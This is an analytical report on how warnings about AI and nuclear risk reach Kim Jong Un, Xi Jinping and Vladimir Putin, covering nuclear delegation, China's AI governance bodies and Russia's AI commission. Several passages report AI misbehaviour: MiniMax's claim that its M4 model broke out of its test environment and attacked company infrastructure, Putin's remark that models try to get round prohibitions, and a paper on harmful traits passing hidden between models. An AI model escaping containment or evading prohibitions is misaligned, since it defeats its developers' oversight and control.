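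The new Article 89 of North Korea's 2026 constitution lets Kim delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state's nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War, which prints the article in *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), calls this the first mention of delegation and says it is unclear whether Kim would really delegate. According to the *Quick Take* in 38 North, the article probably makes public an arrangement that had existed for years. Either way, Kim "may" delegate, so the choice stays with him until a crisis.

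News reports have obscured when North Korea adopted its automatic-strike clause. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, published in May 2026, presents the clause as a revision, though its wording is almost the same as in 2022. The article does give a plausible reason for the new emphasis. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, says the American and Israeli attack that killed much of Iran's leadership was North Korea's "wake-up call."

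### The purge of China's high command

Xi has not published a plan for what happens if an enemy kills him, and he has removed most of the people who would be involved. Five members of the Central Military Commission have been purged. Li Shangfu lost the defence ministry in 2023. Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work, and He Weidong, a vice-chair, followed in 2025. The last two were Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chair, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career political officer in charge of discipline.

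If a nuclear launch needs the commission's agreement, then early in 2026 it needed only the agreement of Xi and one subordinate. The loss of Zhang Youxia's and Liu's advice may matter more. As chief of the joint staff, Liu was the officer best placed to tell Xi that an operation would not work. Both men had fought in the border conflict with Vietnam, and few serving Chinese generals have combat experience.

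The purge also changes the incentives of whoever comes next. In the earlier example based on Egorov and Sonin's model, it took a reward of 11 times the wage to make a very able adviser lie, because the adviser expected safety in return for honesty. If an honest adviser instead has a 20 percent chance of being purged anyway, honest service is worth much less, and the reward needed falls to 7 times the wage. Wu's finding that many of Xi's victims were his own followers suggests that loyalty offers little protection in Beijing. If so, purges make the remaining generals easier to bribe, which gives Xi more reason to distrust them.

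The purge may have been less arbitrary than that. The party's stated reason is usually corruption, and a leader who removes officers for lying about their units' readiness could become better informed. Nobody outside the leadership knows what any of the five told Xi, or whether he fell out with them over their advice.

Kim has reshuffled his high command too. 38 North's *Changes in the KPA High Command* (2026) traces a round of new appointments to a corruption scandal involving a former official in the army's political bureau. The bureau's director now also serves as defence minister. The 2022 study in 38 North found that Kim replaced senior commanders far more often than his father or grandfather did, and expressed doubt that he would trust them with launch decisions.

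### Would a personalist leader choose the machine?

American and Soviet leaders both feared decapitation but responded differently, so that fear alone does not lead a state to automate. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American leaders gave commanders authority to retaliate if they lost contact with Washington and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Soviet leaders, who ran a party regime with a collective leadership, chose partial automation. One possible reason for the difference is that American presidents had little cause to fear a coup and could trust their officers. This is a guess from two cases, but it implies that a leader who fears both the enemy and the army has the strongest motive to automate.

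A leader's wish to hold power in person is a weaker obstacle to handing the launch decision to a machine than it first appears. A system that acts only after the leader's death takes no power from the leader while they are alive, and it carries out the leader's own order, which a successor might ignore. But the leader gives up the chance to call off a mistaken launch, and would probably die in the war that followed. As with autonomous weapons, the engineers could also become a threat to the leader.

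A personalist leader is therefore more likely to accept a machine that only the leader can switch on and that retaliates after a decapitation strike than one that could start a war or overrule a living leader. Encouragingly, Soviet planners rejected a fully automatic Perimeter, which would have solved their problem, because they might not have been able to stop it. That is also the central worry about loss of control over AI. But the Soviet Union had a collective leadership at the time, so the case does not show that one insecure leader would be as careful.

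A leader could also keep sole authority to launch but rely on AI to judge whether an attack had begun. With minutes to decide and no adviser willing to question the software, the leader could end up doing whatever it suggested. Kim told the party's congress in early 2026 to develop AI for national defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War, but there is no public evidence that he plans to use it in nuclear command.

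### How the nuclear states voted

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

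Type of government does not explain this pattern, since three established democracies voted with Russia and North Korea. A vote against the resolution also does not mean that a state wants machines to launch its weapons. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and Xi agreed to the same principle with President Joe Biden in 2024. The American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general, which it saw as a first step towards centralised global control of the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook.

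On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine had boycotted the conference.

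## How do AI warnings reach Xi Jinping, and what has he done with them?

Xi Jinping now says publicly that people could lose control of AI. Chinese scientists said so years earlier, and several official bodies could have passed their warnings up to him. It is harder to judge what he has done in response, because most of the rules that bind Chinese AI companies concern other dangers.

### From the scientist to the leader

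The first warnings in China, as in the Soviet Union, came from scientists. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces them to a small group in the late 2010s. The best known today include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field; Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, which Xue chaired, published ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control, and Xi used almost the same words five years later.

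In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. The British institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and it tests new models for dangerous abilities. When Singer and colleagues examined the Chinese association in mid-2025, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it did not test models. It links existing universities and laboratories, represents them abroad and advises the government. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of its English name.

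The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices the internet, is the lead regulator of AI companies, according to *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The industry ministry is responsible for the AI industry and its technical standards, and the science ministry for ethical guidelines. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, does much of the technical drafting.

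The party's central commissions set the policy that ministries carry out. Xi chairs the commissions for cyberspace and national security, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang heads the one for science and technology. The Cyberspace Administration is also the cyberspace commission's office, so it has a short official route to Xi. A warning can also reach him through a Politburo study session, where an expert usually lectures the party's top leaders before Xi gives his conclusions. These sessions make no rules, but officials borrow their wording. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that the plan's passage on managing AI risk closely follows Xi's remarks at a session in April 2025.

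| Body | What it can do by itself | What it can only recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and university think tanks | Publish research and test models | Any limit on a company |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Speak for Chinese experts abroad | Domestic rules and danger thresholds |
| TC260, the standards committee | Draft technical standards and guidance | Laws and regulations |
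| Industry and science ministries | Guide the industry, issue ethical guidelines | Policy outside their own fields |
| Cyberspace Administration | Issue and enforce binding rules, often with other agencies | A change in the party's priorities |
| Central commissions | Set the policy that ministries follow | Anything Xi opposes |
| Politburo study session | Signal priorities to officials | Specific rules |

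The bodies that test models cannot restrict them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and an institute linked to the industry ministry have all tested models, and some of these tests checked whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals. The results can lead to limits on a company only if the Cyberspace Administration or someone above it acts on them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says of the planned AI talks between Beijing and Washington that a leader's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action.

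Good news about AI seems to reach Xi faster than warnings do. In the weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Xi also wrote a public letter to Yao, but it praised his scientific work. Outsiders do not know what Yao or any other scientist has told Xi in private about the dangers of AI. Historians learned what Kapitsa and Sakharov had told Soviet leaders only from letters and memoirs published long afterwards.

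### What Xi has said about losing control

Early official statements were vague about which dangers AI posed. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, listing it alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and international relations.

The Politburo's study session in April 2025 was only its second on AI. The published summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the association's experts may be influencing the leadership. The timing offers some support, since two months earlier, in Paris, the association had proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human existence. But this language predates the association. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then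 China's ambassador to the United Nations, called for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that wants international limits on the most advanced AI.

Xi's tone changed in 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in DigiChina's *Forum* on his later speech that he warned of loss of control in January, at a study session on future technologies in general. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a change from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

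On 17 July Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. According to Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), he asked how people can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He then called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control.

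Most of that list repeats April 2025, but the phrase "loss of control" (*shikong*) is new. Arcesati calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, though he may have mentioned them earlier, since outsiders see only summaries of the study sessions. Xinhua's digest of the speech, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), kept "always under human control" but left out the new phrase. It placed the demand for control in the second of Xi's four points, after openness and innovation. In the same point, Xi objected to countries that stretch national security too far, a long-standing Chinese complaint about American export restrictions.

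Xi's later remarks returned to the broader wording, at least as briefly reported. In Washington in September, he said that humans must keep control of AI and called for joint efforts against misuse, according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). When he met President Trump in Shenzhen in November, he again called for human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

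### Which measures bind the companies?

Frontier AI developers in China have to obey several sets of rules, most of which deal with matters other than loss of control.

| Measure | Does it bind frontier developers? | Does it deal with loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Yes, for services they offer to the public | No, mainly political content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Yes |
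| Safety commitments by 17 companies | Only as a voluntary promise | They follow an international pledge on severe risks |
| Five-Year Plan, 2026 | No, it guides officials | It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Rules on AI companions, July 2026 | Yes, if they offer such services | No |
| Opinion of the Supreme People's Court, 2026 | Yes, when someone takes them to court | Indirectly, through liability |
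| Export controls on AI, autumn 2026 | Yes, for what they send abroad | Unclear |
| Planned safety standards and legislation | Not yet | Reportedly |

The 2023 rules are the main regulation for generative AI. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert the state, as Jamestown Foundation's *PRC state centric AI governance weakens protection of rights* explains. Providers have to carry out security assessments, but these mainly test for politically sensitive output. The rules don't cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so a system could escape its developers' control during training, or while helping to write the company's code, before the rules applied to it.

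China addresses the risk of losing control of AI mostly in guidance. The Cyberspace Administration oversaw the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose contributors included universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes changes in the second version, published in September 2025. That version warns that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and proposes removing such material from training data. It puts human control first in a new list of principles. For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", meaning some way to cut a system off at once.

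The framework is not binding, but guidance becomes rules faster in China than in the United States. Four months after publishing the first version, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, came into force within the next nine months. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Officials issued a third version on 14 September 2026, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) discusses its treatment of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. But labelling is easy to standardise because an inspector can see whether a label is there, while nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a system will stay under control.

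Xi has also asked for emergency planning since April 2025, and the Five-Year Plan repeats the request. Sheehan and Singer describe the circuit breakers but don't say who would decide to use them. This matters in a personalist regime, where an engineer might expect punishment for shutting down a prized system by mistake but might act too late if they waited for permission.

Rules on releasing models raise a harder choice because many Chinese companies publish open-weight models. Anyone can download and alter these models' parameters, so a company that later discovers a danger cannot recall them. In early July 2026 officials met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. They also discussed making the leak of Chinese model technology a national security offence, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions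 on advanced AI models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Within days Xi praised open-source AI in Shanghai. By late October China had new export controls on AI, and an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* said they did not mean the end of open-weight models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* expects that officials may grade such models by risk.

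Companies have gone further on their own. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that DeepSeek published a policy in December with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The developer MiniMax restricted some abilities of its new model, M4, to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. MiniMax reported that during testing and training, M4 could break out of its closed test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences in response. The article appeared in the Global Times, a party newspaper with an interest in showing Chinese companies as responsible. Even so, MiniMax's warning is the same kind that Anthropic gave about Claude, and it comes from a company within Xi's reach. Singer and colleagues predicted in 2025 that dangers arising at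 home would worry Chinese leaders more than foreign ones.

Courts may put more pressure on developers than the frameworks do. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, summarises an opinion of the Supreme People's Court on software-based generative AI. Under the opinion, anyone harmed must show that the provider was at fault, but the official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care its builders and providers owe. Liability gives companies a reason to control their agents, but it does little about a catastrophe, because it applies only after the harm and no company could pay for damage on that scale.

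A general AI law remains a proposal, though leading legal scholars have included extreme risks in their drafts, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In November 2026 officials were preparing legislation and safety standards covering AI from development to deployment. AiSeek's news digest *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports. If the standards require companies to test for loss of control before deployment, they would be the clearest sign so far that Xi's July speech changed what developers must do.

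### What does "controllable" mean?

Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable" (*kekong*). Arcesati notes that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology over foreign. Another word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. When Xi asks for AI that is *anquan* and *kekong*, engineers may think he wants reliable systems, censors may think he wants politically obedient ones, and chip-makers may think he wants Chinese ones.

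MIRI reads Xi's words as a warning that AI could escape human control, and its memo collects similar remarks by other Chinese officials since 2023. Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Zhang Jun compared ungoverned AI to a runaway horse and wanted humanity to be able to press a stop button. These remarks show that the theme extends beyond one speechwriter. But MIRI chose the quotations to show that China wants to cooperate, so the memo leaves out statements that point the other way. Many of its examples also come from speeches to foreign audiences.

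Arcesati is more cautious. She reads Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks as one hint of worry about how models behave, since an inherent risk would come from the system itself. But she thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders share the concern of AI safety researchers abroad that a capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. A day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that, in her reading, points to a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power.

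A different explanation is China's ambition abroad. In the same DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks, when their models lagged behind American ones and the danger seemed distant. Now that Chinese models are close to the best, a claim to lead the world on AI has to address other countries' fears. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, report that 29 countries signed up to a new Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation just before the conference. Singer and colleagues earlier concluded that the government backed the safety association largely because it wanted a place in international discussions.

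The timing of Xi's 2026 remarks doesn't show whether worry or ambition prompted them. By catching up with American developers, China gained both a better claim to leadership and models that could do serious damage, and either could explain why he spoke up. RANE describes GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding weaknesses in software. The frameworks are hard to explain as diplomacy alone. Officials published the 2025 version at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly met, and it has led mainly to Chinese standards.

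Concern for party control explains much of the remaining evidence. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, including the threat to the security of China's political regime. Sheehan and Singer write that AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. For Xi, the danger of losing control of AI therefore largely overlaps with the danger to the regime.

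A model that does exactly what its users ask, including helping them to criticise Xi, is safe in an engineer's sense but dangerous in the party's. A surveillance or command system could serve the party well and satisfy its censors for years, then fail in a way that nobody can stop. How officials treat such systems would be better evidence of Xi's worries than another speech, but the most important ones would be secret.

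China's binding AI rules so far are best explained by a concern for party control, since they govern what models tell the public. But they do not prove that this is Xi's only concern, because a government equally worried about losing control of AI would probably still regulate content first. Officials have checked for banned content for decades, while the science of testing for loss of control is young everywhere.

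### Can Chinese experts disagree with Xi?

According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior researchers, Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines in public, and some repeat a message that officials have given them. They have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not yet decided, so what they choose to discuss is some evidence of what they think. The warnings are probably not a show for foreigners, according to the essay, because many come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad.

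Within those limits, experts have warned that AI could wipe out humanity. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a state-backed event, Yao said that if people did nothing about the new "species" they were creating, "we are going to be eliminated". Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short or the long term. That year, he and Huang Tiejun, then a leader of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models.

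In February 2026 a commentator of the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng about superintelligence, AI that would surpass people in every respect. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts under a headline that ended "Better slow than sorry". Zeng said that current methods of teaching AI human values would probably fail with such a system, and that it was better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety. He addressed his advice to the whole world and praised China's proposals for governing AI. He did not ask China to stop first or name a Chinese project that worried him.

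Seven months later, in September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, proposed a similar idea, a coordinated slowdown. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and state media spoke of a "Cold War playbook", Lee reports. Zeng, a Chinese scientist, could recommend slowing down as a general principle in a state newspaper, but the government rejected the idea once foreigners made it a proposal that China would have to answer. A fair test of how much room Zeng has left is whether a state newspaper would still print his advice after September.

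Chinese scientists have warned about a technology, and so far the danger they describe lies mostly in the future. None of these warnings told Xi that a decision he had just announced was wrong, as Sakharov's 1961 note told Khrushchev. Warning about a technology is much safer than telling Xi he has made a mistake, so the scientists' freedom to do it is weak evidence that they could object if he decided to deploy a system they thought was unsafe.

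Some experts adapt their message to the party's priorities. Huang later said that the way to deal with AI's dangers was to develop defences faster, and compared slowing AI down to blunting a spear because it is too sharp. He may simply have changed his mind, since many Western researchers hold the same view. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance as fast as AI's abilities, which would not require anyone to stop. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. His position fits the party's formula of balancing development and safety, and may have done more for Chinese safety research than a call for a pause could have.

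It is hard to tell from public warnings whether scientists have influence or only permission to speak. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that much of the academic debate in China seems to have little effect on policy. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely in the near term. Both reports suggest that scientists such as Yao and Zeng hold a minority view, even among experts close to the state.

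Events may have moved Xi more than his scientists did. His sharper language came after a year in which Chinese companies nearly caught up with American ones, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that warnings from Anthropic's own researchers drew attention in China too. The scientists probably supplied some of the words, since Xue's 2021 norms already called for human control. Soviet leaders similarly took up experts' ideas when those ideas served something they already wanted. Xi already wanted an AI industry that obeys the party, and losing control of AI would threaten that too. He has so far shown no sign of wanting to slow the industry.

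## Who advises Vladimir Putin on AI risk?

Putin's spokesman said that Putin does not use AI in his work, TASS reported in November 2025 in *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*. In October 2026 a moderator at the Valdai Club, a yearly discussion forum, asked Putin whether he used chatbots. He joked that he used the presidential administration, which in turn used everything humanity had invented (Ilina 2026, *Путин ответил на вопрос, использует ли он ИИ*). He therefore learns about AI mostly from other people.

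### The commission and the bodies below it

At Sberbank's AI Journey conference in November 2025, Putin complained that the government's existing analytical centre for AI was too weak to run the industry. He ordered a headquarters that could set tasks and check the results, according to *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), a note by the Russian law firm KKMP. Sberbank is a state-controlled bank that also builds AI models.

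Putin turned the headquarters into a presidential commission by decree on 26 February 2026. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* names ten of its members. The last column of the table is an inference from their official positions, since none of them has said what they would lose by giving a warning.

| Member | Post | What a warning about AI might cost |
|---|---|---|
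| Dmitry Grigorenko, co-chair | Deputy prime minister | Slower adoption, for which he is responsible |
| Maxim Oreshkin, co-chair | Putin's deputy chief of staff | Putin's confidence, if the warning proves wrong |
| Andrei Belousov | Defence minister | Delays to military systems |
| Alexander Bortnikov | Head of the FSB, the domestic security service | Little if the danger is foreign, more if it lies in the FSB's own tools |
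| Maksut Shadayev | Digital development minister | Missed adoption targets |
| Maxim Reshetnikov | Economy minister | Growth that the government expects from AI |
| Anton Siluanov | Finance minister | Little, since caution could save money |
| Alexey Dyumin | Presidential aide, formerly Putin's bodyguard | His personal standing with Putin |
| German Gref | Head of Sberbank | Sales of Sberbank's own models |
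| Tigran Khudaverdyan | Former executive of the technology company Yandex | Unclear |

Putin's presidential commission on AI development has to analyse the "key risks and threats" of AI and coordinate measures to neutralise them, but it also has to promote the technology. TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* lists its work on Russia's "technological leadership", which covers large models, computing capacity, chips and the electricity to run them. A member who reported that a Russian model was dangerous would also be reporting a setback in the commission's work to promote AI.

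On 6 March Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin set up a government subcommittee under Grigorenko to handle the practical work. According to KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026), the subcommittee's tasks include choosing where to introduce AI first, planning data centres and developing criteria for Russian models. Any technical safety rule would most likely appear in those criteria. The defence ministry and the FSB have representatives on the subcommittee. Each regional leader had to create a similar commission by 1 June to coordinate AI in the region and send proposals to Moscow.

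On paper, an engineer in a regional power company could use this structure to send a warning upwards. But Putin wanted the speed of AI adoption to become the most important indicator in the yearly ranking of regions' digital transformation. A governor who forwards a warning and switches off a system would fall in that ranking. Local officials in Wuhan had a similar reason to keep quiet about a new virus before their political meetings.

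### Who could recognise a danger?

None of the ten is known as an AI researcher, though Gref and Khudaverdyan have run companies that employ many of them, and Shadayev's ministry deals with the industry every day. Gref is probably the best placed to learn of a fault early, because Sberbank's engineers train models and can test them from the inside. He also has the most obvious commercial reason to play it down. Belousov and Bortnikov can order tests of systems that no company sees, but they would first have to hear from their subordinates that something had gone wrong.

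Dyumin is a former bodyguard of Putin's, and Egorov and Sonin count bodyguards among the people Putin has promoted. Most of the other members are experienced administrators, so Putin doesn't seem to have picked the commission for loyalty alone. Its weakness is that almost all its members manage, sell, fund or use AI, and nobody on the published list has the job of finding fault with the technology.

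Members would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they have good reason to report a danger they are sure of. Early warnings are seldom certain, though. Suppose speaking up costs a member c, and staying silent costs D if the danger proves real and Putin blames that member. With a probability p that the danger is real, self-interest favours speaking up only if

p × D > c

If the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent, warning Putin is in an adviser's interest only if being blamed for silence would hurt the adviser more than fifty times as much as giving the warning. Members of a commission would have even less reason to warn him if they expected to share the blame. Putin could correct this by rewarding false alarms raised in good faith, but the experts whose advice he ignored before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine would have little reason to expect that.

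Putin doesn't rely on the commission alone. Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world* (2025) reports a 90-minute briefing at Sberbank's headquarters that compared AI development across the world. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) reports an April 2026 Kremlin meeting with officials and the heads or representatives of leading Russian IT companies, mainly about faster adoption. The people who brief him clearly pass on some technical detail, since at Valdai he compared the roughly 5 trillion connections in an AI system with some 1,000 trillion in the human cortex. But the companies in these meetings want money, electricity and customers from the state, and warning him about their own products would not help them get any of these.

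### From the 2019 strategy to the 2026 update

Russia adopted its national AI strategy in October 2019. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), an English translation published by the American research centre CSET, shows that the strategy's drafters knew of some of the technical problems. They wrote that neural networks are extremely hard to interpret, but treated this mainly as an obstacle to public trust. They also wrote that creating "strong" AI, able to solve varied problems as a person does, might have negative consequences, which they attributed to the social and technological changes that accompany AI. They did not mention loss of control in either passage.

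The strategy's binding principles include preventing and minimising the risks of AI, but also "technological sovereignty", meaning that Russia should mostly use its own technology. The danger it describes at greatest length is falling behind. According to the strategy, a few leading companies are building barriers against everyone else, and Russia will lag economically if it does not develop competitive AI. The government must report to Putin every year on its progress in carrying out the strategy.

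Putin revised the strategy by decree in February 2024, after chatbots had changed the industry. The revised text defines "trusted" AI as AI that meets safety standards and rules out harm to people or damage to the interests of society and the state. Like the Chinese word for "controllable", this definition can exclude both a system that behaves unpredictably and one that spreads unwelcome opinions. The strategy now also aims for AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles in total to Russia's GDP by 2030, and KKMP reports that Putin wants AI products in all key industries by then.

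On 26 November 2026, again at AI Journey, Putin proposed another update to the AI strategy. He said that having the latest AI was no longer enough and that Russia had to get people and autonomous systems working together smoothly, which meant adapting management, production and social services. Reports differ on when the strategy ends. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) says the existing strategy runs through 2036, while the 2019 text ran to 2030.

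He also called for rules on which steps AI agents may not take without human control, according to Balakirev (2026), in *Путин заявил о необходимости разграничений задач для ИИ и человека*. He said neural networks were becoming cleverer and more cunning and were even trying to get round prohibitions, the same article reports. This was the closest he came that day to a warning about loss of control, but he was discussing how AI agents should make and carry out deals. The economy ministry had just proposed rules on that subject, according to a headline in Vedomosti's *Каким Владимир Путин видит правовое регулирование сферы ИИ* (2026). A rule about who is bound by an agent's contract would do nothing to stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment. A list of actions that always need human approval could help, if it also applied to the army and the security services.

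In the same speech Putin noted a serious rise in incidents involving AI around the world. He called for effectively protecting the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses, but without "excessive prohibitions" or attempts to block technologies, which he thought could not work.

### How a safety finding became an argument for sovereignty

Putin then cited an AI safety paper, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues. The researchers gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write strings of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the trait. Harmful tendencies passed on the same way, even after they filtered the data, but the effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models.

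Putin's summary of the finding was roughly right. Life.ru's *Путин заявил о влиянии ИИ с чужими ценностями на сознание миллионов людей* (2026) reports that he described a model passing its features and preferences through training data to another system with a similar architecture. In most of the experiments, the models also needed a common starting point, but leaving that out is a small error for a head of state. He was further off when he concluded that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their minds.

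The experiments tested only models. They worked because the two models started from nearly the same internal settings, so a small change in one moved the other in the same direction. A person shares no such settings with a chatbot. Chatbots may well influence their users' opinions, but showing that requires studies of users. A human reader would learn nothing from the numbers that carried a preference for owls between models.

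The two readings also lead to different remedies. A safety researcher would conclude that developers must not only check training data for bad content but also know which model produced it and test the new model's behaviour. Putin concluded that Russia should define the safety, quality and behaviour of its own large models, according to RT en Español's *Putin advierte sobre los peligros de la IA* (2026).

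His remedy, training a Russian model from scratch, would help if a Russian company were otherwise going to take a Chinese open-weight model and train it further on text that the same model wrote, because hidden traits could then pass into the Russian product. But a sovereign model would create the same problem inside Russia. If ministries, banks and the army all built their systems on one national model and trained them on its output, a hidden fault in that model could spread to all of them. A policy that steers everyone towards a few domestic models makes it more likely that their systems will share a base model.

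The finding did not lead Putin to his policy, since he had already called dependence on foreign neural networks a matter of sovereignty a year earlier (Sputnik, *Russia Cannot be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks, It's Matter of Sovereignty*, 2025). In 2026 he said that science had now confirmed fears that had been intuitive (Telyashev, *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети*, 2026). Khrushchev treated Sakharov's estimate of fallout deaths much the same way when he approved its publication as propaganda against American tests.

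Nobody outside the Kremlin knows who told Putin about subliminal learning. An adviser may have explained it accurately, and Putin or a speechwriter then used it for a different purpose. Or the adviser may have chosen it because it suited what Putin already believed, as McDermott's account of loyal circles would predict. Either way, the result reached Putin within a year or so of publication, and his speech left out the part that would have been inconvenient for Russian developers. This is only one speech, and leaders in democracies also bend research to fit their plans.

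Putin also said that Russia must never again be in a position where someone presses a button and everything stops working, referring to foreign companies that left the Russian market. China's safety framework recommends such a button, which it calls "one-click control", for emergencies. The two ideas are compatible, since a state can want an off switch that only it controls. But Putin was worried about foreigners shutting down a useful system, and his reported remarks do not cover who in Russia would shut down a dangerous one.

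At Valdai he had warned of "digital totalitarianism", in which people lose their individuality and algorithms that somebody else has set up govern their behaviour. Here too the danger is that the wrong people control AI, whereas safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that nobody does.

### What can Russia decide?

Russia trails the leading AI developers, and Putin has admitted that some countries invest far more. He also said that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive and may never earn enough to repay the banks that finance them. A Russian decision to halt frontier AI development would therefore have little effect on the leading developers. Putin's decisions matter more for how the Russian state uses AI that others have built or that Russian companies can match.

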